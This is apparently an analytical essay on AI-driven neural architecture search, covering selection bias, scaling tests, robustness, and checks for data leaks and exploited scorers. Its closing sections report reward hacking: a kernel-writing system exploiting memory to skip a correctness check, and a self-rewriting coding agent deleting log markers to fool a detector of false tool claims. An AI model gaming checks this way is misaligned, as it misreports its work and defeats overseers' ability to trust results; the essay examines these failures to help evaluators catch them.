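*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) tested the correction on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and the system kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small selection set. Hu and Tang also scored the candidates on 600 questions that the loop never used. With 16 selection questions, between 1% and 51% of the winner's lead over the other candidates remained on fresh questions. Shrinkage reduced the error in the winners' average lead from 5.0 points to within 0.6 points. The bell-curve formula overestimated the winner's lead when a few candidates were extremely bad, because they widened the measured spread without making the top of the ranking more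 reliable.

Their model also includes an error that shrinkage cannot remove. Every candidate's gain is measured against the same baseline, so if the baseline scored low by chance, every candidate looks better by the same amount. The only fix is to retrain and retest the baseline as thoroughly as the candidates.

At the end of whole runs, the score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 selection questions and by 1 to 5 points with 256. Stricter rules for accepting a change did not reliably produce better final instructions, so correcting the score seems to matter more for reporting a result than for finding one. Scoring the first and last versions on 64 unused questions removed the bias on average, though a single estimate was still off by about 6 points.

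### Screening, then starting again

An architecture search can avoid most of the winner's curse with this procedure:

1. **Screen.** Train every candidate once, cheaply, and rank them.
2. **Freeze a shortlist.** Write down the finalists, the baseline and the planned comparison, and change none of them afterwards.
3. **Retrain with new seeds.** Train the finalists and the baseline again, the same number of times each, and throw away the screening scores, since those are the ones that luck helped to choose.
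4. **Test once on held-out data**, and feed nothing from this test back into the search.
5. **Report every candidate tried**, including the failures. Without the number of candidates and the spread of their scores, a reader cannot work out the selection bias or the shrinkage.

With seed noise of 0.2 points, averaging 16 runs per architecture reduces the noise to 0.05. If ten shortlisted architectures were equally good, the top score would still exceed their average by about 0.08 points, compared with 0.65 for the best of 1,000 single runs. This takes 176 extra training runs, including 16 for the baseline. Publishing the results of all ten finalists lets readers allow for the remaining bias.

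### ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch, the agent system that searched for improvements on DeltaNet, followed part of this procedure. It screened small models, retrained the survivors at larger sizes and, in the 2026 revision of the paper, tested the finalists on benchmarks that the search had not used. The paper's tables are detailed enough to check much of the result.

One agent proposes a change and writes the code, another trains the model and deals with crashes, and a third analyses the results for later rounds. The agents also have notes drawn from nearly 100 papers on linear attention. After the first 200 experiments, the system refreshes its pool of the 50 best candidates once every 50 new results. Xu and colleagues define a candidate's fitness as

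$$F = \frac{1}{3}\left[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + J\right]$$

The two $\Delta$ terms are the candidate's improvements over DeltaNet in training loss and benchmark score. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ maps each improvement to a number between 0 and 1. $J$ is a language-model judge's rating, based on novelty, complexity and efficiency, on a scale where DeltaNet gets 5 and Gated DeltaNet, a stronger human design, gets 10. The judge's input also includes the measured results, so those count twice.

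The revised paper narrows the field as follows:

| Stage | Model size and training data | Architectures |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 20 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | 1,773 |
| Better than DeltaNet in the search | the same | 1,350 |
| Retrained at a larger size | 340 million parameters, 1 billion tokens | about 150 |
| Counted as state of the art | the same | 105 |
| Finalists | 1.3 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 5 |

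The benchmark scores used in the screening were very noisy. Each benchmark used a sample of 500 questions, so the standard error is about 2.2 points for a single score and about 0.8 for an average over seven benchmarks. On the seven for which Xu and colleagues report averages at this size, DeltaNet scored 36.23% and Gated DeltaNet 36.60%, a difference of 13 questions in 3,500. Random guessing would average about 37% on the same tests. The models may have had some skill on a few of the seven, but the average was of little use for telling good architectures from lucky ones.

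The scores of the 105 winners suggest that little of the benchmark advantage seen at 20 million parameters carried over to 340 million. The nine architectures with the highest benchmark averages at the smaller size scored 39.6% there, and the nine with the lowest scored 36.4%. At 340 million parameters, the same two groups averaged 43.5% and 43.4%. This comparison somewhat understates the value of the screening, because the table omits architectures that failed at the larger size. Training loss was probably a better guide than benchmark scores, since each training step covers about half a million tokens.

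The 340-million-parameter results are harder to attribute to luck. All 105 designs beat Gated DeltaNet on both loss and benchmark average, with a lead of 0.27 to 2.48 points on the benchmarks. If the new designs were no better than Gated DeltaNet, luck in their own training runs would not put about 70% of them ahead on both measures. An unlucky baseline run could do so, as could a training recipe that suited the new designs better. The tables give one score for each baseline at this size, and the documented recipe has a single peak learning rate.

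### What the finalists show

The five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used during the search and by 0.29 points on the new ones. One of the five scored 55.74% on the search benchmarks, just below DeltaNet's 55.76%.

Because the finalists were trained from scratch at a larger size, lucky seeds from the earlier stages can't explain these gains. The search may still have favoured designs that suit its own benchmarks, which would explain why the gain is smaller on the new ones. Luck in the final runs could also affect the results, especially luck in the single DeltaNet run, which is the baseline for all five comparisons. If seed noise in the average is 0.25 points, as in the 3-billion-parameter experiment, the mean lead of five models over one baseline run has a standard error of about 0.27. The 0.77-point gain is nearly three times that, and the 0.29-point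 gain is about equal to it.

The true noise is probably larger, since these models were smaller and trained on only 15 billion tokens. Some of the new tests are also short. QA4MRE-2011, a reading test, has 120 questions, so each correct answer adds 0.83 points to its score. Two or three more correct answers per finalist on that test alone would produce the 0.29-point gain in the average.

Tuning the rival architectures carefully might also have closed the gap. In Allen-Zhu's comparisons at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, most differences between architectures nearly disappeared once every model had been tuned. The differences became measurable at one to two trillion tokens.

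Xu and colleagues take a more favourable view. The gains persist, though they are smaller, from 20 million to 1.3 billion parameters and on tests that the search did not use. Xu and colleagues also report that the search is reproducible. They ran it twice more with a different language model, collecting 120 results each time. The best fitness totals, before division by three, were 2.52 and 2.43, and the areas under the two best-score curves differed by less than half a percent.

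That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the best score so far can only rise, and two searches that drew their scores at random from the same distribution would also produce similar curves. In one rerun, the best total was 2.35 after 20 results and was still 2.35 after 100. The rerun figures measure fitness during the search, which includes the judge's rating, so they don't show that a second search would find architectures that still perform well at larger sizes.

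### The first version and its critics

The 2025 version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. Its abstract called the system the first demonstration of artificial superintelligence for AI research, compared its designs to a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, and announced a scaling law for scientific discovery. The revised version is titled *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, and its abstract drops all three claims. It still reports 105 state-of-the-art architectures and says the best one improves on DeltaNet by nearly three times as much as Mamba2 does. Xu, Mi and colleagues (2026) reported that best gain as 0.97 points in *ASI-Evolve*, which appeared between the two versions.

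The first version reported 106 winners and about 400 architectures trained at 340 million parameters, while the revision reports about 150 architectures trained at that size. The revised table also leaves out SpectralContextMixer. Its training loss at 20 million parameters was 5.15, well above DeltaNet's 4.57, and the first filter was supposed to remove such designs.

The first version's finalists had 340 million parameters and beat DeltaNet by an average of 1.78 points over eight benchmarks. More than half of that lead came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, on which the finalists averaged 59.8% and DeltaNet scored 52.2%. DeltaNet's score was unusually low, since Gated DeltaNet scored 60.1% and Mamba2 scored 59.2%. A program that always answered yes would get about 62%. On the other seven benchmarks, the finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.95 points. They beat Mamba2 by an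 average of 0.47 points over all eight.

Online commenters suspected early on that the winners had been lucky. *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, a post that the forum LessWrong rejected for insufficient quality, gives a more detailed critique, and two of its objections are sound. One is that the paper gave no evidence that the judge's ratings were calibrated or that separate judges agreed. Persuasive writing could inflate those ratings. The choice of which designs to develop depended on the judge, although the finalists' measured scores did not.

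The other objection is that the scaling law rests on one graph, in which the number of winning architectures rises in a straight line with GPU-hours. The graph is even weaker evidence than the post says. The count would also rise in a straight line if every candidate had the same small chance of passing the filters, whether by merit or by luck. A search that learned from its results should find winners at an increasing rate, at least for a while.

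Settling the doubt about the finalists would take about 8,000 GPU-hours, compared with the 20,000 that the first version of the paper gave for the search. With seed noise of 0.25 points, detecting a 0.29-point gain takes about 12 runs of each architecture, or 72 runs for the five finalists and DeltaNet. By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, one run needs about $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or roughly 110 hours on a GPU that sustains $3 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second.

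## Testing at larger scale, on other tasks and under attack

Retraining an architecture with new seeds tests its lead only at one size, on one kind of data and on the scores the search measured. People usually want to use the architecture in a larger model, often for other tasks, and they care about properties the search may have ignored, such as speed and resistance to attack.

A gain at 20 or 150 million parameters can disappear in a larger model for several reasons. The new component may supply something that only small models lack. For example, a short convolution picks up phrases of two or three words, which a larger transformer may learn without help. Small models also get short training runs, which favour architectures that learn quickly. The best learning rate changes with model size, and may change by different amounts for different architectures. Some abilities barely exist in small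 models, so a search that tests only small models cannot select for them. Rankings can even reverse, as the common-sense ranking did in the Context-First DeltaNet tests.

### Comparing curves instead of points

To see where a gain is heading, researchers train both architectures at several sizes and fit a curve to each. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + a\,C^{-b}$$

where $C$ is the training compute, $E$ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, $a$ sets the height of the curve and $b$ sets how fast it falls. The compute-equivalent gain at $C$ is the compute that the baseline would need to match the new architecture's loss, divided by $C$. A gain of 2 means that the baseline needs twice as much.

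In an invented example, with $C$ in units of $10^{18}$ operations, the baseline follows $2 + 2.0\,C^{-0.10}$ and the new architecture follows $2 + 1.8\,C^{-0.08}$:

| Training compute (operations) | Baseline loss | New architecture's loss | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 4.00 | 3.80 | 2.9 |
| 10¹⁹ | 3.59 | 3.50 | 1.8 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.26 | 3.25 | 1.1 |
| 10²¹ | 3.00 | 3.04 | 0.7 |
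| 10²² | 2.80 | 2.86 | 0.45 |

The curves cross at about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. A team that stopped at 10²⁰ would have won every comparison, but the shrinking gain would already have warned it. When both curves have the same $E$, the gain is

$$G(C) = \left(\frac{a_0}{a_1}\right)^{1/b_0} C^{\,b_1/b_0 - 1}$$

with subscript 0 for the baseline and 1 for the new architecture. Equal exponents give a constant gain. If the new architecture has the larger exponent, its gain grows with compute.

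Curves fitted to three or four sizes are uncertain, and a small error in $b$ becomes a large error in predicted loss at a thousand times the compute. A team can check its fit by leaving out the largest size, recording the predicted loss for each architecture at that size, and only then training the two models. The learning rate also needs to be tuned for both architectures at every size, or the curves will partly reflect differences in training setup.

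### What happened to earlier designs

Human-designed architectures had this problem before agent-designed ones did. Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase, at about 220 million parameters, and trained them on the same data. Most brought no meaningful improvement, and those that helped were mostly minor changes or had been developed in that same codebase. They used the baseline's training settings throughout, which may have held some variants back, but a change that works only with special tuning is also less useful.

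*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay et al., 2022) compared ten architectures at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters and found that the best one changed with scale. The Evolved Transformer, which came from an evolutionary search, had an advantage over the ordinary transformer at small sizes but lost it at larger ones. The ordinary transformer was seldom the best at a given size, but its performance improved most reliably with scale.

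*Primer*, by So and colleagues (2021), is the best-known searched design from this period to have done well at larger sizes. So and colleagues ran an evolutionary search over small language models, written as programs of basic operations, which produced a modified transformer. They traced most of its advantage to squaring the output of the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adding a short convolution after the projections that produce attention's queries, keys and values. At 1.9 billion parameters, Primer matched the transformer's performance with a third of the training compute, a compute-equivalent gain of about 3. So and colleagues also tested it in three codebases, which answers part of Narang and colleagues' objection.

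Others have since adopted the squared ReLU. Nvidia used it in Nemotron-4 340B, a language model released in 2024, and so did participants in a public contest to train a small GPT model as fast as possible. According to a comment in the contest's code, it is only 1–2% better than GELU, another common activation. Adoption shows that the change does no serious harm at large scale, but it doesn't confirm a threefold gain for the whole design.

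### Composer

Acun, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Composer*, searched with networks about a thousandth the size of the ones they wanted. A standard transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which process each token separately. Composer keeps these two kinds of layer but changes their order and proportions. It works in three steps:

1. It trains small networks on MAD, a set of six synthetic tasks such as recalling an earlier item or copying selected tokens, with 800 training examples per task. The networks have either six layers and 400,000 weights, or 16 layers and 1.1 million weights. Six layers allow only 64 arrangements. Sixteen allow 65,536, so the search trains 100 of them, using a statistical model of the scores so far to choose each one.
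2. It takes the group of candidates with the best scores and, for each position in the network, chooses the kind of layer that most of them have there.
3. It widens the layers and adds depth. "Stacking" repeats the whole small network, while "stretching" lengthens each run of identical layers in proportion.

The six-layer search produced two attention layers followed by four MLP layers. Acun and colleagues scaled up this result by stacking it, and the 16-layer result by stretching it. They used the layout of Llama 3.2, a family of language models from Meta, as the baseline and trained it from scratch with the same recipe. The comparison is therefore with Llama 3.2's layout, not with Meta's released models, which had far more training.

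Both designs had lower loss than the baseline at every size and budget in the main comparison, which ran from 350 million to 3 billion parameters. Acun and colleagues also report average accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks:

| Parameters | Llama 3.2 layout | Composer, stacked | Composer, stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 55.4% | 56.0% | 56.7% |
| 1 billion | 58.0% | 60.9% | 61.1% |
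| 3 billion | 59.2% | 61.0% | 62.0% |
| 8 billion | 69.3% | 69.7% | 70.4% |

The lead is largest at 1 billion parameters, the size at which the researchers also tuned Composer. They chose the search tasks, the voting rule and the method of enlargement by training billion-parameter models and comparing their loss on the web-text dataset used for the final comparison. At 8 billion parameters, the leads are only 0.4 and 1.1 points. The paper gives the same budget, 4 × 10²⁰ operations, for every row, which would allow an 8-billion-parameter model to train on only about 8 billion tokens. That cannot plausibly explain a ten-point jump over the 3-billion-parameter model, so the largest models probably trained on more tokens.

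The tests against human designs are more revealing. Each of these models has about 1 billion parameters and trained on 37.5 billion tokens:

| Layout | Loss | SciQ | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.80 | 80.6% | 58.7% |
| Striped Attention, one attention layer per two MLP layers | 2.81 | 80.0% | 59.0% |
| Sandwich Transformer | 2.77 | 83.4% | 59.9% |
| Composer, stacked | 2.77 | 87.6% | 60.8% |
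| Composer, stretched | 2.77 | 87.9% | 60.8% |

The stacked design and this version of Striped Attention contain the same layers, nine attention layers and 18 MLPs, in a different order. The 0.04 difference in their loss is therefore good evidence that order matters. Seed noise probably doesn't explain the difference, since the loss of Narang and colleagues' baseline varied by only about 0.005 between seeds early in training.

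But Composer's designs only match the loss of the Sandwich Transformer, a human design from 2020. Most of their lead over it in average accuracy comes from SciQ, a set of science questions. On the other five benchmarks, the stacked design leads by an average of 0.3 points and the stretched one by 0.15. SciQ scores can also vary a lot between runs. In the earlier comparison by size, the stacked billion-parameter model scored 83.2% on SciQ despite a longer training run, though the stretched one again scored about 88%.

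The 0.03 advantage in loss over Llama's layout corresponds to a modest compute-equivalent gain of about 1.3. With the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) fitted in their Chinchilla study of language-model scaling, a model of this size would need about 28% more tokens to lower its loss by that much. The estimate is rough because their data differed. The gain also doesn't seem to grow with model size. Acun and colleagues plotted the best loss against model size and found slopes of −0.630 for Llama's layout, −0.628 for the stretched design and −0.612 for the stacked one.

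### How well Composer's small models predicted large ones

Acun and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.97 between six-layer candidates in the search and the same designs at 1 billion parameters. The correlation is based on five candidates, including one with no attention layers and one with only attention layers. Almost any proxy would rank those two last. The six-layer search identified the bad designs, but its top scorer, with four attention layers and two MLPs, did worse at 1 billion parameters than the design chosen by vote, which had the opposite proportions.

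Other small-scale searches failed. Acun and colleagues scored models of one or two million parameters on BabiStories, a collection of synthetic children's stories, and the search chose a network made almost entirely of MLP layers. At 1 billion parameters, this network performed worse than Llama's layout at every training budget. A search on web text with similarly small models found a design that beat Llama's only slightly, and by less as the training budget grew. Using larger models on the same web text guided the search better, but it took more than 25 GPU-days.

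This experience matters for searches that stop at small sizes. In *Searching for Autoregressive Neural Architectures from Fundamental Operations*, Woehrle, Ericsson and colleagues (2026) extended einspace to sequence models, which gives the search far more freedom than rearranging two kinds of layer. They compared their designs with models of about 300,000 parameters on MAD, and of 10 to 20 million on BabiStories and Shakespeare's plays. They present the results as a proof of concept, and the results don't show how the designs would perform at a billion parameters.

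Composer has a better record than that, but important tests are missing. Acun and colleagues compared it with only five random arrangements at 1 billion parameters. They name long texts, complex reasoning and sizes above 8 billion as open questions. Testing on long texts is the most pressing need, because long-range recall depends on attention, and the new designs have nine or ten attention layers while Llama has 16.

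### AIRA-Compose and AIRA-Design

Pepe, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Discovery of Neural Architectures*, had language-model agents run a similar search. In AIRA-Compose, 11 agents had 24 hours to arrange standard components and test candidates with millions of parameters. Pepe and colleagues then enlarged the best designs to 350 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters. This produced 14 architectures in two families: AIRAformers, which are transformers, and AIRAhybrids, which combine transformer layers with Mamba.

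At 1 billion parameters, they report that the new designs consistently beat both Llama 3.2 and the designs found by Composer. AIRAformer-D improved accuracy on downstream tasks by 2.4% over Llama 3.2, and AIRAhybrid-D by 3.8%. These two designs were selected from a group of 14, so some selection bias is likely.

The claims about scaling are stronger and concern different designs. Pepe and colleagues report that AIRAformer-C "scales" 54% faster than Llama 3.2 and 71% faster than Composer's best transformer, and that AIRAhybrid-C outscales Nemotron-2, a hybrid model from Nvidia, by 23%. If 54% faster means an exponent $b$ that is 54% larger, each tenfold increase in compute would multiply the compute-equivalent gain by about 3.5, and a thousandfold increase by about 40. That would be an extraordinary advantage for a new arrangement of known components. Three model sizes, the largest with 3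 billion parameters, are too few to establish it, but comparing a single well-tuned pair of larger models would be a strong test.

The same figures imply that Composer's best transformer scales about 10% more slowly than Llama 3.2. Acun and colleagues' own scaling slopes differ in the same direction, which suggests that Composer's lead narrows as models get larger. This comparison is the closest thing to a replication of Composer, but it is not independent, because Acun and two of her co-authors also worked on AIRA-Compose.

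In AIRA-Design, 20 agents wrote new attention mechanisms and training scripts. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark of long sequences, their designs came within 2.3% of the best human result on matching documents and within 2.6% on classifying text. On the Autoresearch benchmark, which limits training time, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 reached 0.968 bits per byte (a measure of prediction error; lower is better), which is better than the best published value. The agent could also change the training recipe, so this score doesn't isolate the architecture's contribution.

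### Searched designs in released models

Some designs found by search, such as Liquid AI's LFM2, have gone into products. Nvidia has also used search to modify existing models. Its Puzzle method, which Bercovich and colleagues described in 2024, trains substitutes that need less computation for each block of a finished language model, measures their quality and running time, and computes the combination that best meets limits on speed and memory. Nvidia then trains the new network to imitate the original. From Llama 3.1 70B, Puzzle produced a 51-billion-parameter model that processed text 2.17 times as fast and kept 98.4% of the original's benchmark accuracy. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) applies this kind of compression to hybrid models that use only some of their weights for each token.

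These are some of the best-tested results of architecture search, because the evaluator can compare the finished network with its parent at full size. But they support a narrower claim than the one Composer is pursuing. Puzzle shows that a search can make a trained model faster with a small loss of quality, while Composer tries to find a layout that learns better from the start.

### Other tasks, with the domain hidden

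An evaluator can test whether an architecture transfers by retraining it on new data, or test whether the search method transfers by rerunning the whole search on new tasks. NAS-Bench-360 and Unseen NAS test the search method, which may produce a different architecture for each task.

NAS-Bench-360 has ten tasks, including tagging sounds, predicting distances within proteins and classifying heart signals, and supplies a specialist human design for each. In the results Jeong and colleagues collected, GAEA DARTS beat a general-purpose image network on seven of the ten tasks but beat the specialist designs on only three. A method with a good record on photographs can therefore beat a general-purpose network on unfamiliar data and still lose to a design by someone who knows the field.

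An agent built on a language model may recognise a task and recall a published architecture for it. The result would then measure the agent's memory more than its ability to design. Unseen NAS began as a competition in which participants could not see the evaluation datasets. Its organisers chose data shapes and split sizes that resembled well-known benchmarks, to avoid revealing the subject. Jeong and colleagues kept the test blind for AgentNAS by calling each task "TASK_X" and giving the model only the input and output shapes, the loss and the direction of the score. The model could still run code to examine the data, but it identified the subject of only one of the seven tasks, Chesseract, which asks for the outcome of a chess game from a board position.

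Unseen NAS also divides tasks into those for which an expert could design a strong network from domain knowledge and those for which this is nearly impossible without special tools. Of the seven tasks that Jeong and colleagues used, AgentNAS had the best result on the three in the second group and lost to a conventional search on the other four. One would expect the opposite pattern if it had relied mainly on remembered designs. The evidence is thin, since one of the three leads disappeared over ten seeds and the other two come from single runs. Even with the names hidden, a model could recognise a familiar kind of data without saying so. Running the same tasks with the names revealed would show how much recognition helps.

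### Attacks and shifted data

A search that rewards only accuracy may find architectures that are easy to attack. The best-studied attack on image classifiers changes each pixel slightly, in the direction that most increases the network's error, until the network misclassifies a picture that looks the same to a person.

Pang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, compared searched image classifiers with hand-designed ones. The searched networks tended to be more vulnerable to altered inputs, to corrupted training data and to theft of the model's function by repeated queries. Pang and colleagues attribute this to scoring candidates after short training runs, which favours architectures that learn fast because their loss changes smoothly as the weights change. The same smoothness helps an attacker who follows the gradient. They suggest making cells deeper and using fewer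 connections that skip layers.

Other results are more mixed. Devaguptapu and colleagues (2021) found that searched networks were more robust than hand-designed ones on small datasets and under weak attacks, but less robust on larger datasets and harder tasks. Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked every distinct architecture in NAS-Bench-201. Among networks with the same number of parameters, average accuracy under attack ranged from 20% to 41%. This range suggests that robustness depends on the particular layout, and that knowing a network was found by search is of little help in predicting it.

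The training recipe can matter more than either. Madry and colleagues (2018) trained a wide image network on attacked pictures, which raised its accuracy under a strong attack from 3.5% to 45.8% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures from 95.2% to 87.3%. If users will train their networks this way, a fair comparison of robustness requires training both architectures this way too. Wu and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark for such comparisons by applying this training across the NAS-Bench-201 space. Surviving these attacks is evidence of robustness, but only formal verification can rule out every small change that might fool a network.

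Searched image networks have lost about as much accuracy on shifted data as their original accuracy would predict. On the new ImageNet test set that Recht and colleagues collected, the accuracy of NASNet, a searched design, fell from 82.5% to 72.2%, and that of ResNet-152, a human design, fell from 78.3% to 67.0%. NASNet rose from fourth place to first among the models tested. More accurate networks generally lost fewer points, so NASNet's smaller drop isn't evidence of special robustness. There is less evidence of this kind for language models. Composer's evaluation, for example, includes no adversarial prompts, and its benchmarks are all short question-answering or sentence-completion tasks.

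### Speed and memory on real hardware

The number of arithmetic operations a network needs can be a poor predictor of its speed. *MnasNet* (Tan and colleagues, 2019) compared two image networks on a phone. MobileNet needed 575 million multiply-add operations and took 113 milliseconds per image, while NASNet needed 564 million and took 183 milliseconds. NASNet's cells consist of many small branches, and a processor loses time starting each operation and moving its results through memory. Tan and colleagues therefore timed candidates on real phones during their search.

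Composer shows an error in the other direction. Acun and colleagues' formula for the work in an attention layer has no term for the length of the text. By that formula, the stacked billion-parameter design needs 3–4% more arithmetic per token than Llama's layout. Yet in measurements across model sizes, Composer's designs processed about 25% more tokens per second during training. They have fewer attention layers, so they spend less time comparing tokens with each other, which the formula leaves out. If the team used this formula to set its training budgets, its equal-compute comparisons were slightly unfair to its own designs.

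Acun and colleagues timed text generation on one Nvidia H200 processor at lengths from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens, after three warm-up prompts. At 1 billion parameters, the new designs took about 25% less time than Llama's layout. Their key-value cache, which stores the attention layers' information about earlier tokens, was 1.69 times smaller. The cache saving can be calculated without an experiment, because the cache grows with the number of attention layers, and dividing Llama's 16 by the new designs' nine or ten gives 1.69 on average. The time saving also depends on the hardware, so a buyer with a different processor would have to time the models again. The timing tests used random weights, which is valid for measuring speed but doesn't show whether the faster models still answer correctly at 32,000 tokens.

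## Checking for data leaks and exploited scorers

Retraining a network usually lowers a score that was due to luck, but it may not lower an invalid score. If an architecture has access to the answers it has to predict, it has that access with every seed and at every size, so repeating the runs only makes the result look more reliable.

Searches that write code are especially prone to data leaks and exploited scorers. An agent can introduce an error in any line, and because the search keeps whatever scores best, it keeps the errors that raise the score, whether or not the agent intended them. The architecture may use information it won't have in practice, the training code may read test data, or the scoring code may measure the wrong thing.

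### How a leak lowers the loss

The code that trains a language model processes a whole text at once to save time, so the tokens to be predicted sit in memory next to the ones the model may use. Standard attention uses a mask to block each position's access to later ones. Convolutions, fixed-size memories and normalisation steps have no such mask, so their designers must ensure in other ways that each output depends only on the tokens up to that point.

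Take a toy layer that reads the digits 3, 1, 4, 2. It should add a tenth of the previous digit to each digit, but an indexing error makes it add a tenth of the next one:

$$h_t = x_t + \frac{x_{t+1}}{10}$$

The outputs are 3.1, 1.4, 4.2 and 2.0. In all but the last, the digit after the decimal point is the one the model has to predict. If the digits are random, a model that can't see the next digit can do no better than give each of the ten possible digits a probability of 1/10, for a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.30. A model with this layer can learn to read the digit after the decimal point and give the right answer a probability of 99.9%, for a loss of 0.001.

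An evaluator can use the same idea as a test by training a small copy of the architecture on random tokens. If its loss on fresh random sequences is clearly below the logarithm of the number of possible tokens, the architecture has a leak.

### The causality check

A more direct test, which needs no training, is to change the last digit and check whether any earlier output changes. In the example, changing it from 2 to 7 makes the outputs 3.1, 1.4, 4.7 and 7.0. The third output has changed although the first three digits are the same, so information is flowing backwards.

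Kim, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *The Mask Is Not the Model*, apply this to every layer of a network:

1. Generate a random sequence of tokens, and make a copy with a different last token.
2. Run both through the network, with caching off, and record every layer's output.
3. At each layer, find the largest difference between the two runs, ignoring the last position.
4. If a difference is above a tiny threshold, the network leaks, and the first layer where this happens is the source.

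In a correct network the difference should be exactly zero, because both runs do the same arithmetic on the earlier tokens. Kim and colleagues planted 192 leaks in eight public models, and the check traced every one to the right layer. Inspecting the attention masks found none, because they had planted the leaks in the layers' outputs and left the masks unchanged. In a smaller comparison, checking only the network's final output detected all 96 planted leaks without locating them, which is enough for an evaluator who only needs to know whether to reject a result.

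The check can also miss a leak. Kim and colleagues first used sequences of 48 tokens, but some architectures process text in chunks of 128 or 256 tokens, so these short tests never ran the code that connects the chunks. With longer sequences, they found leaks in two released models, Zamba2 and Nemotron-H, starting exactly at the chunk boundary. The error is in fallback code that runs when certain optional GPU software is missing, so it affects many research set-ups but perhaps not commercial servers.

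Three other models seemed clean only because they had loaded incorrectly and gave the same output for any input. An evaluator can catch this failure by first planting a leak in the loaded model and confirming that the check detects it. Trying several random sequences also helps, because some leaks depend on the input. For example, a layer that selects the highest-scoring tokens in the whole text leaks only when a later token changes the selection.

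A similar test finds leaks between items in a batch, the group of examples that a network processes together. For example, if a layer uses the batch average and the test file lists its images class by class, the average reveals the class. To check for this, the evaluator keeps one example fixed, replaces the others and compares the outputs for the fixed one.

A future-token leak stops helping when a model generates text, because the later tokens don't exist yet. A model that has a very low loss but writes badly may therefore have a leak. The small Context-First DeltaNet showed a similar mismatch on one retrieval task, where it did well only when the evaluator supplied the correct earlier tokens. This could have other explanations, and the larger version's success at the same task is evidence against a leak, but the causality check could show in seconds whether there is one.

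Humans designed Zamba2 and Nemotron-H. As of October 2026, there seems to be no published, confirmed case of an automatically found architecture that won because of a leak. This is only mildly reassuring, because a leak would probably go unnoticed in a search run without the check.

### The alarms in ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch checks for leaks at several stages. Before training, automated code analysis and a language-model reviewer examine each proposal, including its causal masking. During training, a monitor stops any run with an abnormally low loss, a very long compilation time or less than half the baseline's speed. Xu and colleagues also discard any architecture whose training loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because it probably leaks. They run the strict causality check only when they retrain the remaining architectures at 340 million parameters.

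The 10% rule catches only large leaks. In one reported comparison at the search size, DeltaNet's loss was 4.39, so the rule would discard anything below 3.95. If a faulty design leaked the next token at one position in 20 and otherwise predicted as well as DeltaNet, its loss would be about 4.17, an improvement of 5%. The best design in that comparison improved on DeltaNet by 6.4%, so the faulty one would look like a strong candidate. The later causality check should remove it, but by then it may have been the parent of many other designs. The rule could also discard a design with a genuine improvement of more than 10%.

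Checking every candidate before training would avoid both problems. Kim and colleagues' check took at most half a second on a model with 135 million parameters, without a GPU. At half a second each, checking all 1,773 candidates would take about 15 minutes.

### Scorers that measured the wrong thing

The best-known failure of scoring code in automated design concerns speed. In February 2025, the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system in which language models write GPU kernels, small programs that run a network's operations on a graphics processor. The company claimed its kernels were 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims* reports that other people could not reproduce this and that one user measured a threefold slowdown. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100×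 Performance Gains* (2025) reports that Sakana AI admitted within days that its system had found a memory exploit that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

KernelBench, the benchmark for these kernels, ran a correct reference program before the candidate. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) identifies this order as a weakness. A candidate that computes nothing can then pass if the scorer reads its answer from memory that still holds the reference's result. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists this among the common exploits.

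A short calculation can expose some of these results. A GPU that reads 3.35 terabytes a second from memory needs at least 0.3 milliseconds to read a gigabyte of input. If a kernel appears to finish in 0.01 milliseconds, it hasn't read all of that input.

Seven months later, Sakana AI published a correction, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). A new version of the system averaged a speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when tasks with loopholes were excluded. Some kernels had shown false speed-ups of 50 to 120 times. Besides the loopholes involving memory, some tasks compared the candidate with a needlessly slow reference, and others had outputs so small that rounding error could swamp them. The paper's new benchmark tests each kernel with several input sizes and starting states,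 and times it in more than one way. An architecture search that rewards speed needs the same precautions.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a different kind of exploit, by a coding agent that rewrites its own program. In one experiment, the researchers tried to stop the agent from falsely claiming to have used tools. Their code added special markers to the log whenever a tool really ran, and the scorer looked for markers that the language model had made up. One version of the agent got a high score by removing the markers from the log, despite instructions to leave them alone. This left the scorer with nothing to detect but did not fix the false claims. The researchers also found that such exploits were more frequent when the agent could read the checking code, so hiding that code helps but is not enough.

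### A private score

One defence is to keep a second score hidden from the search. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the two scores can diverge. Coding agents built 30 kinds of program, from a reader for a simple data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests checked each feature separately, and the hidden tests combined those features.

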